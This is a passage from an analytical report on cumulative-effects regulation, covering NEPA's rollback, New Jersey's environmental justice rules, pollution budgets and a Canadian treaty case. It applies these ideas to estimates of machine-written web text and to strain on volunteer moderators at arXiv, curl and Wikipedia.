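The Ninth Circuit addressed this problem in a case about a project in northern Idaho, where logging companies had cut nearly 40,000 acres since the 1960s and 12 of the 14 watersheds were in poor condition or at risk. The Forest Service had acknowledged past damage in general terms, but the judges wanted it to list the earlier projects and describe the harm they had done, partly so that the public could judge whether the new one would turn out better. The Council responded with a 2005 memorandum that allowed agencies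 to describe the combined present effect of past actions without listing them. In a later case, the court deferred to this approach but still found the Forest Service's description too vague.

Despite their criticism, Duinker and Greig reasonably argued that an agency should start from the present and compare the future with a project to the future without it, since no decision today can undo past damage. That is the right way to measure what a project adds. But to judge whether the addition is tolerable, an assessor must also know how much damage the place has already suffered. Nelson and Shirley (2022), in *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts*, add that choosing between a pristine past and the present as a baseline involves a value judgment about what condition people want, and that ordinary assessments tend to hide this judgment.

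Finally, assessors can call a project's effect insignificant because it is small compared with the total. The review of the Kearl oil sands project in Alberta concluded that it was unlikely to cause significant environmental harm, although forecasters expected it to release 0.5 percent of Canada's annual greenhouse gas emissions. Two hundred such projects would emit as much as the whole country, and each could pass the same test. The size of a contribution is relevant, since refusing one small project may achieve little. But the comparison becomes more misleading as conditions get worse, because a larger total makes each addition look smaller. Nelson and Shirley note that some courts have instead found that even a small addition to an already degraded environment can be significant.

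### Harms that NEPA did not count

Under NEPA's 1978 rules, which the Council reprinted in *Regulations for Implementing the Procedural Provisions of the National Environmental Policy Act* (2005), economic or social effects did not by themselves require an impact statement. If a federal decision put 5,000 people out of work but left the land, air and water unchanged, the agency did not have to prepare one. If physical effects already required a statement, the agency also had to discuss the economic and social effects connected with them. A study of a dam would therefore cover the effects on farmers whose land it flooded.

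The Supreme Court set the other limit in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). In March 1979, one of two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident, and many residents left their homes for several days. When the owner wanted to restart the other reactor, which had been shut down for refueling at the time, a residents' group argued that regulators should study the psychological harm this would cause to people who feared another accident, and the damage to their communities. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling.

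The justices accepted that health includes psychological health, but held that NEPA covers an effect only if it has a reasonably close causal connection to a change in the physical environment. Restarting the reactor would release warm water and a little radiation, and regulators had studied both. The residents' distress would come from a risk, and a risk that has not materialized is not a change in the physical environment. The justices also worried that agencies would need psychiatric expertise and could not easily distinguish people harmed by fear from people who simply opposed a policy and should object through politics.

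The ruling did not exclude every psychological injury. Justice Brennan, who agreed with the result, suggested that distress from directly sensing a physical change could still count. Regulators could also still study what an actual accident would do. But a harm did not fall under the law just because it was severe. The Court gave the example of federal standards strict enough to force hospitals to close. Even if many people died for lack of care, their deaths would not be environmental effects.

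The appeals court had thought it relevant that these residents had already lived through one accident. In the language of cumulative assessment, the accident may have made them more vulnerable to the stress of a restart. The Supreme Court answered that NEPA concerns the future effects of future actions. Under these two limits, NEPA would not have required a study of a fall in the reliability of public information or a loss of work among translators, however large.

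### Repeal, restoration and repeal

In 2017 President Trump ordered changes to speed up environmental reviews, and in July 2020 the Council repealed its definition of cumulative impact. Under President Biden, it restored the definition in April 2022. After Trump returned to office, he revoked the 1977 order on which the Council's power to issue binding rules had rested. The Council then removed all its NEPA regulations, effective in April 2025. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final in January 2026.

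While the Council was considering public comments on the removal, the Supreme Court narrowed NEPA itself in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on 29 May 2025. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil from the Uinta Basin in Utah. The board's impact statement did not fully analyze the extra drilling at one end or refining at the other, partly because the board regulates neither. An appeals court found the statement inadequate, but the Supreme Court reversed. It held that judges must give agencies "substantial judicial deference" on what to study, and that agencies need not evaluate the effects of projects separate in time or place from the one under review.

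The railway ruling comes close to contradicting the 1978 definition, which counted other people's actions. The case concerned effects elsewhere that the project might encourage, whereas cumulative analysis concerns several projects that burden the same place. But in its September 2025 guidance, the Council interpreted the ruling broadly. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the Council told agencies that they need not consider effects they cannot prevent because a third party would cause them.

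The Interior Department, which oversees the federal coal leases at issue in *Kleppe*, published its own rule on 24 February 2026. As the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) explains, the department rescinded more than 80 percent of its NEPA regulations and no longer requires cumulative analysis. It moved its remaining policies into a handbook. In June 2026 the Council also withdrew 18 guidance memorandums it had issued since 1976.

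A judge could still find a duty to consider combined effects in NEPA itself, because the 1975 ruling on dumping off Connecticut relied on the law and its history, years before the Council wrote its definition. *Seven County* makes such a finding harder. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program timeline, which runs to the end of June 2026, lists no later ruling that restored the regulations.

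### The case for and against the rollback

Congress had created the Council to advise the president, and the Council removed its rules mainly because it believed that, without the 1977 order, it had no power to bind other agencies. A panel of federal appeals judges had reached the same conclusion in November 2024, although neither side in the case had raised the issue. Most of the court's active judges later called that part of the opinion unnecessary to the result. A district judge in North Dakota agreed with the panel in February 2025, but an appeals court vacated that decision in July, after the Council had removed the rules.

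This argument may well be correct, but it has no bearing on whether cumulative analysis is useful. Supporters of the change also made practical arguments to the Council on Environmental Quality. They said that opponents of development had used NEPA to delay important infrastructure, and that each agency could design a process to suit its own work. In *Seven County* the justices similarly complained that fear of lawsuits had led agencies to write ever longer statements and spend ever more time on them. Having to study 26 other projects for one mine gives some idea of the burden.

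Opponents replied that the rules had provided a common approach since 1978 and that removing them would create uncertainty. The Council on Environmental Quality received about 108,000 comments, of which some 90,000 were form letters and 457 were unique. None changed the Council's view of its own authority. Behimer and Courchesne criticize *Seven County* for giving agency decisions in general a level of deference that the Court had previously reserved for predictions "at the frontiers of science".

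Smith found that agencies could satisfy the courts with a thorough, data-based study of cumulative effects, even if it was imperfect, which weakens the claim that judges demanded the impossible. But even agencies that won in court faced a real burden, and many studies were too poor to be informative.

It is harder to tell whether disclosure protected the environment. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program credits NEPA reviews with improving many agency decisions. Nelson and Shirley, who found provisions on cumulative effects in 113 national laws, argue that such studies can reveal harmful activities that nobody regulates and create pressure to control them, but they think weak implementation has left most of this potential unused. In its 1997 handbook, when agencies had been required to study cumulative effects for almost twenty years, the Council acknowledged that the environment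 was still changing in unwanted ways despite better federal decisions, and attributed this largely to those effects.

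## What has happened where cumulative effects can block a project?

A New Jersey law passed in September 2020 requires the state's environmental regulator to refuse some permits because of the burdens a community already carries. Under the detailed rules, which took effect in April 2023, the regulator can turn down a new scrapyard that meets every emission limit. Under NEPA, by contrast, a federal agency may still approve a project after finding that it has a serious cumulative effect.

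### Which facilities and communities New Jersey covers

The law applies to eight kinds of facility, including major sources of air pollution, incinerators, landfills, scrap metal yards and very large sewage plants. Hospitals that burn their own medical waste are exempt. The law covers applications to build a new facility, expand an existing one, or renew the air permit of a major source, if the site is at least partly in an "overburdened community".

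An overburdened community is a census block group (usually 600 to 3,000 residents) where at least 35 percent of households have low incomes, at least 40 percent of residents belong to a minority or a state-recognized tribe, or at least 40 percent of households have limited English.

The three tests determine only where the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection (NJDEP) looks for a cumulative burden. None of them measures pollution, so NJDEP still has to establish that a burden exists there.

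### How the regulator compares communities

NJDEP uses 26 stressors in eight categories. They include air pollution, traffic, contaminated sites, possible lead exposure, lack of tree cover and unemployment. For each stressor, it finds the county and state medians among communities that are not overburdened, and uses the lower one as the benchmark. A stressor above its benchmark is "adverse". NJDEP then counts the adverse stressors and compares the total with a benchmark chosen the same way.

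Suppose a neighborhood exceeds the benchmark for 17 of the 26 stressors. The median count is 11 in the rest of its county and 13 in the rest of the state. NJDEP uses the lower median, 11, as the legal threshold, so the neighborhood's total of 17 exceeds it.

The department considered using only one reference area. In comments quoted in the New Jersey Appellate Division's *In the Matter of the Adoption of N.J.A.C. 7:1C* (2026), it explained that a county benchmark alone would give weak protection in heavily industrial counties, where even the better-off places are polluted, and that a state benchmark alone would give weak protection to poor communities in the rural south.

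This method avoids the weights that can reverse a ranking in a composite index, but it discards even more information about magnitude. A neighborhood slightly above the median for diesel exhaust gets the same single mark as the worst in the state. The median is also a low threshold, because about half of the communities used to set it exceed it for any given stressor, though the law does not protect them. NJDEP chose the median because it gave the most protection and left little room for argument about whether a community was already burdened.

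### When the state must refuse a permit

The company writes an impact statement on the existing stressors and what its facility would add. It sends the statement to NJDEP and the municipality and holds a public hearing. NJDEP must then wait at least 45 days before deciding. The decision depends on whether the facility can avoid adding to the burden and on the type of permit the company is applying for.

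| Application | If the facility would add to a total that is already too high |
|---|---|
| New facility | NJDEP must refuse, unless the facility serves a compelling public interest |
| Expansion of an existing facility | NJDEP cannot refuse under this law but sets conditions |
| Renewal of a major air permit | NJDEP cannot refuse under this law but may set conditions |

To show a compelling public interest, a company must prove that its facility mainly serves an essential environmental, health or safety need of that community, and that the need cannot reasonably be met another way. Water infrastructure or a project that reduces sewage overflows might qualify. NJDEP may consider whether residents support the project, but not its economic benefits.

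A company that wants to build or expand a facility must first propose every feasible way to avoid adding to the stressors, and then every feasible way to reduce at the site what it cannot avoid. Finally, it must propose improvements elsewhere in the community, first to the stressors the facility worsens and then to others. Cost counts in deciding what is feasible, with one exception. An expanding major source of air pollution, or a new one that claims a compelling public interest, must install the most effective control technology that is technically possible, regardless of cost. The company can reject a technology only for engineering reasons or because of its environmental side effects or energy use.

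The law is much stricter with new facilities than with existing ones. An old incinerator can keep running when its permit is renewed, while the state may have to refuse a cleaner new one. This protects investments that companies made under earlier rules, but refusals can then only stop a burden from growing, and any reduction has to come from permit conditions.

### What the rules have done to permits

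NJDEP made its first decision under the rules on 5 June 2025, more than two years after they took effect. It approved the expansion of a recycling center in Linden, according to NJDEP's *Environmental Justice Newsletter* (2025). Besides the pollution controls the company had offered, the state required a program to reduce engine idling, a study of the truck fleet and a plan for engaging with the community.

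By June 2026, 39 applications had triggered a review, but only a small portion had reached a final decision, according to Trinity Consultants' *June 2026 New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection (NJDEP) Industrial Stakeholders Group Meeting Summary* (2026). Some applicants had offset their added emissions with cuts elsewhere. The law intends this result, and an official who could only disclose the total could not have secured it.

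Counting refusals would miss companies that never apply. According to Inside Climate News' *The Fight Over New Jersey's Tough Environmental Justice Law Is Now in the Courts*, a business association official said in January 2026 that the rules have had "a chilling effect", and the scrap recyclers called them an "existential threat" to their industry in a court petition the next month. If companies are staying away from overburdened neighborhoods, the law may be doing what its supporters wanted. If they are giving up on recycling plants altogether, some waste will probably go to landfills instead. NJDEP did not estimate beforehand how many facilities companies would decline to build, which makes it hard to tell the size of either effect.

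The best-known dispute concerns the Ironbound, a Newark neighborhood beside a port, an airport and a trash incinerator. A sewage plant there lost power in Superstorm Sandy in 2012 and released hundreds of millions of gallons of raw sewage. Its owner wants a gas-fired backup generator, which would be the neighborhood's fourth power plant. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that NJDEP approved it in July 2024 with 11 special conditions, under a 2021 administrative order rather than the new rules. A community group and the city went to court, and by March 2026 two judges had halted construction while the cases continued.

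The new rules might not have stopped the generator either. The state could have treated it as an expansion, which it cannot refuse, or accepted that preventing sewage spills is an essential need. Residents would then have argued that batteries or another source could supply the backup power. That is a better question to argue about than whether one more generator is small compared with everything already there.

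### The challenge in New Jersey's courts

A scrap recyclers' association and a group linked to a construction engineers' union appealed against the rules. On 5 January 2026 three appellate judges unanimously rejected every argument.

**Lost jobs.** The challengers argued that NJDEP contradicts itself by counting unemployment as a stressor while ignoring the jobs a new facility would bring. The department answered that it could not reliably measure or enforce promises of local hiring, and that a plant's workers may live elsewhere. A facility outside the neighborhood could also employ its residents without adding to their pollution. The judges found this reasonable and noted that legislators had required regulators to weigh economic growth under other environmental laws but not under this one.

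The reply is convincing about vague promises, but less so about a company willing to sign a binding contract to hire residents, since the rules exclude that benefit too. NJDEP's decision is easier to defend as a judgment that people should not have to accept more pollution to find work.

**Cost.** NJDEP expected its rules to have "little or no impact" on jobs. It conceded that some companies might hire fewer people to pay for compliance, and that it could not fully estimate what each company would spend. It predicted that better health and higher property values would make up for the expense. The New Jersey Appellate Division held that state law requires an agency to describe the expected effects but not to quantify them. The court therefore upheld the rules without deciding whether their benefits outweigh their costs.

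Companies complained that the standards were too vague for them to know which conditions would be enough. The judges replied that applicants propose the first set of conditions and can ask NJDEP for the community's data in advance. The objection has little force when officials determine whether a community is already overburdened, because they use a formula. It has more force when they then decide how many off-site improvements a company owes, but rules precise enough to settle that in advance would probably suit few sites.

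The state Supreme Court agreed in July 2026 to hear a further appeal. According to *New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules* (Antzoulis, 2026), the court will review whether the rules can cover facilities in unpopulated areas next to an overburdened community, whether long-running facilities without the required approvals count as "new", whether the air technology standard is valid, and whether NJDEP should have issued its online map through formal rulemaking. The rules remain in force during the appeal. The appeal does not cover the exclusion of economic benefits or the use of the median, so both will remain whatever the court decides.

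The union's group has also asked the justices to reconsider how far New Jersey courts should defer to agencies, since the US Supreme Court ended a similar practice in federal courts in 2024. The appellate judges relied heavily on deference in this case. The question could matter well beyond it, because a legislature that wants regulators to weigh 26 burdens will inevitably leave them gaps to fill.

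### Race and the Louisiana injunction

One of New Jersey's three tests is a neighborhood's racial makeup. Courts use the constitutional guarantee of equal protection to strike down most racial classifications, but the challengers' main claims did not include a violation of it, so the ruling does not settle whether the test would survive an equal protection challenge.

Critics object that a scrapyard owner may face a stricter rule because of the race of the people next door. Supporters can reply that the test applies to places, that white residents of a covered neighborhood receive the same protection, and that a permit is refused only if the measured stressors are high. The state could reduce the legal risk by relying on income, language and pollution alone; California's index ranks communities without using race. But the law would then no longer cover some minority neighborhoods that are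 not poor, and legislators passed it partly to correct a history of placing polluters in communities of color.

A federal court in Louisiana has blocked a different approach, which relied on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI prohibits racial discrimination by bodies that receive federal money. EPA's regulations under it also prohibited disparate impact, which means burdening one race more than others, even unintentionally. In 2022 the agency began investigating whether Louisiana's permits had this effect on Black residents of the industrial corridor along the Mississippi. In negotiations, it pressed the state to analyze cumulative impacts. Louisiana sued in May 2023, and EPA closed the investigation the next month.

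In *Louisiana v. EPA*, Judge James Cain issued a preliminary injunction in January 2024 and a permanent one that August. The final order bars EPA and the Justice Department from enforcing their disparate-impact regulations under Title VI against anyone in Louisiana. The state had argued that Title VI itself covers only intentional discrimination, and that even the regulations did not contain the demand for cumulative analysis. The judge wrote in January that "pollution does not discriminate," but officials decide where its sources go. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations nationwide.

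The injunction restricts what federal agencies can demand under a civil rights law that does not mention cumulative effects. It does not prevent a state legislature from passing a law like New Jersey's. New York did so in 2023, and some observers think its law may prove even tougher, according to Inside Climate News.

### Pollution budgets

New Jersey's regulators ask whether one more source is too many. A pollution budget instead limits the total load a place can receive and divides it among all the sources, old and new. Under the US Clean Water Act of 1972, a state must list the rivers, lakes and bays that remain too polluted after ordinary permit limits, and calculate for each pollutant the most that the water can receive each day and still meet its quality standard. This figure is the total maximum daily load:

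total load = permitted sources + diffuse and natural sources + margin of safety.

Permitted sources, such as factories and sewage plants, discharge through a pipe. Diffuse sources include rain running off farmland. The margin covers errors in the calculation.

Suppose a river can take 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day but receives 140. The state sets aside 10 kilograms as a safety margin and 15 for natural sources, which it cannot reduce. That leaves 75 for three sources that now release 125, so each must cut its load by 40 percent.

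| Source | Now (kg a day) | Allowance (kg a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | 40 | 24 |
| Town sewage plant | 35 | 21 |
| Farms | 50 | 30 |
| Natural sources | 15 | 15 |
| Margin of safety | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 140 | 100 |

Equal percentage cuts penalize a factory that cleaned up voluntarily last year, even though they look fair. The state could instead require the largest cuts from whoever can make them most cheaply. Science can help set the total of 100, but dividing it is a political decision. The division also depends on which polluters the law can compel to cut. If the farms ignore their allowance and keep releasing 50 kilograms, only 25 are left for the factory and the town, which would have to cut their combined 75 by two-thirds.

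The main advantage of a budget is that the regulator does not have to prove which source made a particular person ill. In the neighborhood between the three factories, each factory adds 6 units of soot, and people fall ill above 10. A resident who sues one factory over her asthma ordinarily has to show that its soot, more likely than not, caused it. Each factory can reply that the other two supplied 12 of the 18 units, so all three may escape liability. A regulator with a budget of 9 units allots 3 to each factory, and then has to prove only that one of them released more than 3.

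A budget requires evidence of how the total released relates to harm in the population and how much each source releases. A regulator can often get this evidence much more easily than a plaintiff can link one source to one person's illness, because a state can put a meter on a pipe. Budgets are therefore attractive for diffuse harms such as information pollution.

### A treaty as a limit on the total

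In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), the limit came from a treaty promise. When the ancestors of Blueberry River First Nations, an Indigenous community in northeastern British Columbia, joined Treaty 8 in 1900, the Crown assured them that they could continue to hunt, fish and trap, except on land it "took up" for purposes such as settlement, mining or logging. Over the following decades, the province authorized gas wells, pipelines, roads and logging across their territory, one project at a time.

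Blueberry River argued that the projects together had left too little healthy land for its members to live as the treaty had promised. It did not ask the court to overturn any particular permit. Much of the evidence was maps, which showed that 85 percent of the claim area lay within 250 meters of an industrial disturbance and 91 percent within 500 meters. Members also testified about places where they could no longer hunt.

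These percentages are much larger than the share of land that industry physically occupies, because the measure counts a strip half a kilometer wide along a narrow road as affected. Some animals avoid roads and cleared lines, so the strip is a reasonable indicator for hunting, but the percentages depend on how wide it is.

The province argued that it would breach the treaty only if no meaningful right to hunt remained. Justice Emily Burke held that a significant reduction in the ability to exercise the rights was enough, and that the province had no adequate way of taking cumulative effects into account when it issued permits. She barred it from authorizing further activities that would add to the breach, but suspended that order for six months so the two sides could negotiate. The province did not appeal.

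The treaty also solved the problem of the shifting baseline, though few communities have such a document. Burke could compare the present with the way of life that the Crown had promised to protect, however many wells the province had already approved.

An interim agreement in October 2021 provided C$65 million, mostly to restore land and protect the First Nation's way of life. It let 195 previously approved projects go ahead and put 20 in sensitive areas on hold. A fuller agreement in January 2023 created a C$200 million restoration fund and limited new disturbance from oil and gas to 750 hectares a year in the claim area.

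The sudden stop was hard on companies that had obeyed every rule, when the province could no longer lawfully grant new permits. But the uncertainty arose largely because the province had set no limit for decades. Companies that know they have 750 hectares to share can plan around that limit, even if they want more.

### Do binding limits reduce the burden?

New Jersey has made too few decisions to show a pattern. Water pollution budgets have a longer, mixed record. For a 2013 report, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, asked state officials about long-established budgets. The officials said 83 percent of these budgets had met their targets for permitted sources, but only 20 percent had met them for diffuse sources such as farms. These are the officials' own assessments, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The Clean Water Act gives EPA no direct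 power to make landowners cut their runoff.

The most ambitious budget covers the Chesapeake Bay, which receives water from six states and Washington, DC. In 2010 EPA limited nitrogen to 185.9 million pounds a year, a cut of about a quarter, and divided the total among the states. Farm and building groups argued that the law let EPA set a total but not divide it, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015. The states were supposed to have every necessary measure in place by 2025, but they missed the deadline for nitrogen and phosphorus, mainly because of farm runoff.

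The evidence for air is more encouraging. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA limits the concentration of fine particles in outdoor air, whatever their source. Where an area exceeds the limit, the state must plan reductions, and a large new plant generally has to obtain offsetting cuts from other sources. In *What Caused Racial Disparities in Particulate Exposure to Fall?* (2023), Currie, Voorheis and Walker combined census records with satellite-based estimates of pollution. The gap between Black and white Americans' exposure has narrowed since 2000, and they attributed more than 60 percent of that narrowing to the Clean Air Act. The law made no reference to race, but it forced the largest cuts in the dirtiest places, where Black Americans were more likely to live. This is good evidence that a limit on total pollution can relieve the people with the heaviest burdens, but it concerns one pollutant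 that regulators can measure well.

*Regulating a Thousand Cuts*, a book by the legal scholar Rebecca Nelson, offers a way to understand these differences. Nelson argues that laws on cumulative harm need to perform four functions. Conceptualization means deciding what to protect and how much change is too much. Information means collecting and sharing data on the total harm and its sources. Regulatory intervention means changing what the sources do, through permits, payments or other tools. Coordination means getting separate agencies and governments to act together.

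NEPA produced information but led to little intervention. The Chesapeake states had an agreed total, good data and a common plan, but little power over farms. New Jersey can intervene strongly, but only through the permits that one department issues to eight kinds of facility. Its law counts traffic as a stressor, but it doesn't cover a new warehouse that draws hundreds of diesel trucks a day into the same neighborhood as one of these facilities, unless the warehouse site is also one of the eight kinds.

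## Can information pollution be assessed in this way?

A pollution budget for information, like one for a river, would require knowing how much goes in, who puts it there, and how the total relates to harm. Researchers can now roughly estimate how much machine-written text is on the web, but they know much less about who adds it and whom it hurts.

### What would count as a dose

Machine-written text is not a stressor in itself. For example, a hair salon that has a chatbot tidy up its website harms nobody. Information pollution can come from unreliable content or from sheer volume, and each burdens different people.

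| | Unreliable content | Excess volume |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed population | Readers | People who check what others submit, and authors waiting in the same queue |
| Dose | How many misleading items a person reads, and how often | Items arriving, multiplied by the minutes each takes to check |
| Harm | Mistaken beliefs, bad decisions, lost trust | Unpaid work, delay, good material that goes unseen |

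Information pollution can harm someone who avoids AI. She may believe a false health claim that AI wrote, and she may spend her evenings deleting such claims as a volunteer editor.

*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes a cumulative problem of this kind. Lawful design decisions by many companies can together reshape what the public reads, in ways that are hard to attribute to any one company. However, the analysis deals mainly with people who use AI products, and it does not measure the harm.

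### How much of the web is machine-written?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues made the most careful estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web, in 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a program trained to recognize machine writing, and ran English pages through a second program that measures how predictable the text is to a language model.

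Detectors can mistake human writing for machine writing and the reverse, so the team measured both errors. Almost nobody published machine-written pages before 2022, so a detector that flagged a page from those years was almost certainly wrong. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages and 28.5 percent of the bilingual ones. The team also tested the detectors on text known to be machine-written. Open Pangram caught about 73 percent of the English text but only 36 percent of the text in other languages.

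The simplest way to correct for both errors is

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If a detector with the English error rates flagged 25 percent of a set of pages, the true share would be (25 − 4.5) ÷ (72.5 − 4.5), or about 30 percent. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate model that let the error rates vary with the kind of page. They estimated that 24 percent of all pages and 32.8 percent of English-only pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The overall share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

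In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive and main detector for the Pew Research Center but got a much lower figure. In a random sample of 10,000 English pages from July 2026, 10 percent showed significant signs of AI authorship. Part of the gap comes from method. The Pew team did not adjust its figure for AI-written pages that the detector missed, and it set the detector more strictly, so that it flagged only about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42 percent of the archive.

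These differences do not seem to explain the whole gap. If every machine-written page in the Pew sample was long enough to pass the length test and the detector missed a quarter of them, the 10 percent would become about 23 percent, still well short of 33. Visokay and colleagues' figure is probably closer to the truth because they corrected for errors that the Pew team left in, but the correction depends heavily on test collections with a lot of text from 2023-era models. An assessor would have to treat the English share as uncertain by a factor of about three.

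The two teams agree that machine-written text is much more common on commercial sites than on university or government ones, and that its share is rising. Bestvater and colleagues also found it on more than a third of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. But only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random selection.

### Good enough for totals, not for individuals

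A detection error that hardly affects a national estimate can be serious for the person who wrote the page. Suppose a website receives 10,000 English reviews, 2,500 of them written by machines. A detector with Open Pangram's error rates on English pages would catch about 1,800 of the machine-written reviews but would also wrongly flag about 340 human ones. If the site set the detector to flag only one human text in 1,000, it would wrongly flag seven or eight. But *NormDetect* (2026) reports that detectors at such strict settings miss about half of machine-written text, so about 1,250 machine-written reviews would go undetected.

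An accusation of using AI can harm a writer. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. A regulator can measure what a factory discharges, but no one has an equally reliable way to tell whether a writer used AI.

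### From pages to readers

The share of pages containing AI text does not measure people's exposure to it, because many pages have almost no readers. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by PageRank, a score based on how many important sites link to a site. The score can be interpreted as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend there. AI text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in the highest-ranked group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 percent of pages in the lowest-ranked group, made up largely of small businesses and personal sites.

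Across the whole period, the most central group had about 4 percent of the pages but 30 percent of the PageRank. Weighting the August 2026 figures by PageRank instead of by page lowers the overall share from 24 percent to between 15 and 21 percent. This is only a rough guide, since real readers find pages through search engines, social media and habit rather than by following random links, but it suggests that counting pages overstates the share people see.

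Small local newspapers may be an exception. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which detected AI use in about 9 percent of the articles, mostly at small local outlets. Readers in a town with one newspaper can't easily compare its reporting with another's.

The evidence on research papers comes mostly from computer science. According to a summary by HKUST Library, a 2025 study found signs of AI use in up to 22 percent of computer science papers, but when reviewers checked 200 papers by hand, only 1 percent disclosed it.

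For images, a good estimate is harder to find. *Dream machine* (2026) gives Google's count of more than 100 billion items that carry SynthID, its invisible watermark for AI-made media, by May 2026. That number measures production by one company's tools, and many of the items may never have been shared.

None of these figures measures how much of the material is false or useless. In these figures, a rabbit breeder who uses AI to correct her grammar counts the same as a site that uses it to invent medical advice. Researchers are in the position of chemical assessors who have measured a pollutant's concentration without knowing its toxicity.

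### The arXiv queue

The effect of volume is easier to measure, and the clearest case is arXiv, the largest online archive of preprints (research papers shared before peer review). Volunteer moderators check submissions for basic standards of scholarship. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of a new policy, gives the monthly totals for three Septembers.

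| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

The total took about eight years to double and then doubled again in two years. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions.

Moderators can check only so many papers, just as a river can absorb only so much pollution. Suppose a team can check 1,000 papers a day and 950 arrive. If 100 authors then each send one more paper a day, 1,050 arrive and the team falls behind by 50. After 20 working days the backlog is 1,000 papers, and everyone who submits waits an extra day. No single author caused the delay, and each could truthfully say that one paper takes only a few minutes to check. Unlike the soot in the three-factory example, the backlog keeps growing as long as more than 1,000 papers arrive each day.

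A relatively small proportion of arXiv authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, according to Thomas Dietterich, chair of its editorial advisory council (Gault, 2026). He said good papers can be "delayed for days or weeks as a result". Some of the people whose papers are delayed have presumably used no AI at all.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a calendar month and three under consideration at once. October still set another record, with 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher without the cap, and one month is little evidence, but the cap limits each source rather than the total. If every submitter sent the permitted two papers, about 21,000 people would be enough to match October's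 record. According to the physicist's blog telescoper (2026), the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting.

The cap followed a series of narrower restrictions. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers that had not passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work. A researcher quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubted that staff could enforce the bans on such a scale. SocArXiv, a smaller social science archive, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to ease pressure on its moderators, as its director Cohen (2026) explained.

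### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Boboris writes that AI tools are "helping drive" the increase but does not estimate their share. Telescoper attributes most of the growth to AI without a calculation. A rough estimate can be made from the published totals. Monthly submissions grew by about 9.6 percent a year from September 2016 to September 2024. At that rate they would have reached about 24,700 in September 2026. The actual figure was about 15,700 higher, so nearly four-fifths of the rise over those last two years is growth beyond the earlier trend.

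Part of that excess may reflect interest in AI as a subject rather than the use of AI to produce papers. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the same two years, according to Avasthi (2026). On the other hand, the earlier trend probably already included some AI-assisted papers, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and this would make the calculation understate AI's effect.

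Estimating how much of the excess is pollution is harder still. AI-assisted papers can be good, and arXiv permits them if authors disclose the assistance and the work meets its standards. Boboris reports that many new submissions fall short and that moderators see more "thin papers of narrow scope", but does not say how many. Moderators have to spend time on good papers too, so their workload can rise even if average quality does not fall.

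### Software, Wikipedia and image marketplaces

Volunteers elsewhere have similar queues. The free program curl, which transfers data between computers, runs on billions of devices and has a security team of seven. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that three or four people examined each report of a supposed security flaw, and that each person spent between half an hour and three hours on it, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. About a fifth of that year's reports were worthless and machine-written, and only about 5 percent had identified a real flaw. In January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports, to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

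By these figures, about three-quarters of the reports were neither genuine nor obvious machine output, so AI was not the only source of the burden. AI has also helped the project. In September 2025, a researcher who used AI tools sent a list of possible defects that led to about 50 corrections.

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff flagged more than 5 percent of the new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024 as machine-written, using detectors set to wrongly flag 1 percent of older articles. The flagged articles tended to be of lower quality, and many promoted a business or a point of view. A year later, English Wikipedia's editors agreed that administrators could delete articles with unmistakable signs of unchecked machine writing, such as invented references, without the usual week of discussion. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that visits by humans had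 recently fallen by about 8 percent from a year earlier, and it attributed this partly to search engines that answer questions directly. Fewer visitors probably means fewer future volunteers to find and remove such articles.

In online image marketplaces, buyers' attention is the scarce resource. The economists Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam studied a large marketplace that began to admit AI-generated images. The total number of images for sale rose sharply, while the number of human-made ones fell. Buyers had more choice, so it would be odd to call the marketplace polluted for them. But each additional image makes the work of an illustrator who doesn't use AI harder to find, and any earnings she loses as a result are labor displacement.

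### Do small doses add up in people's minds?

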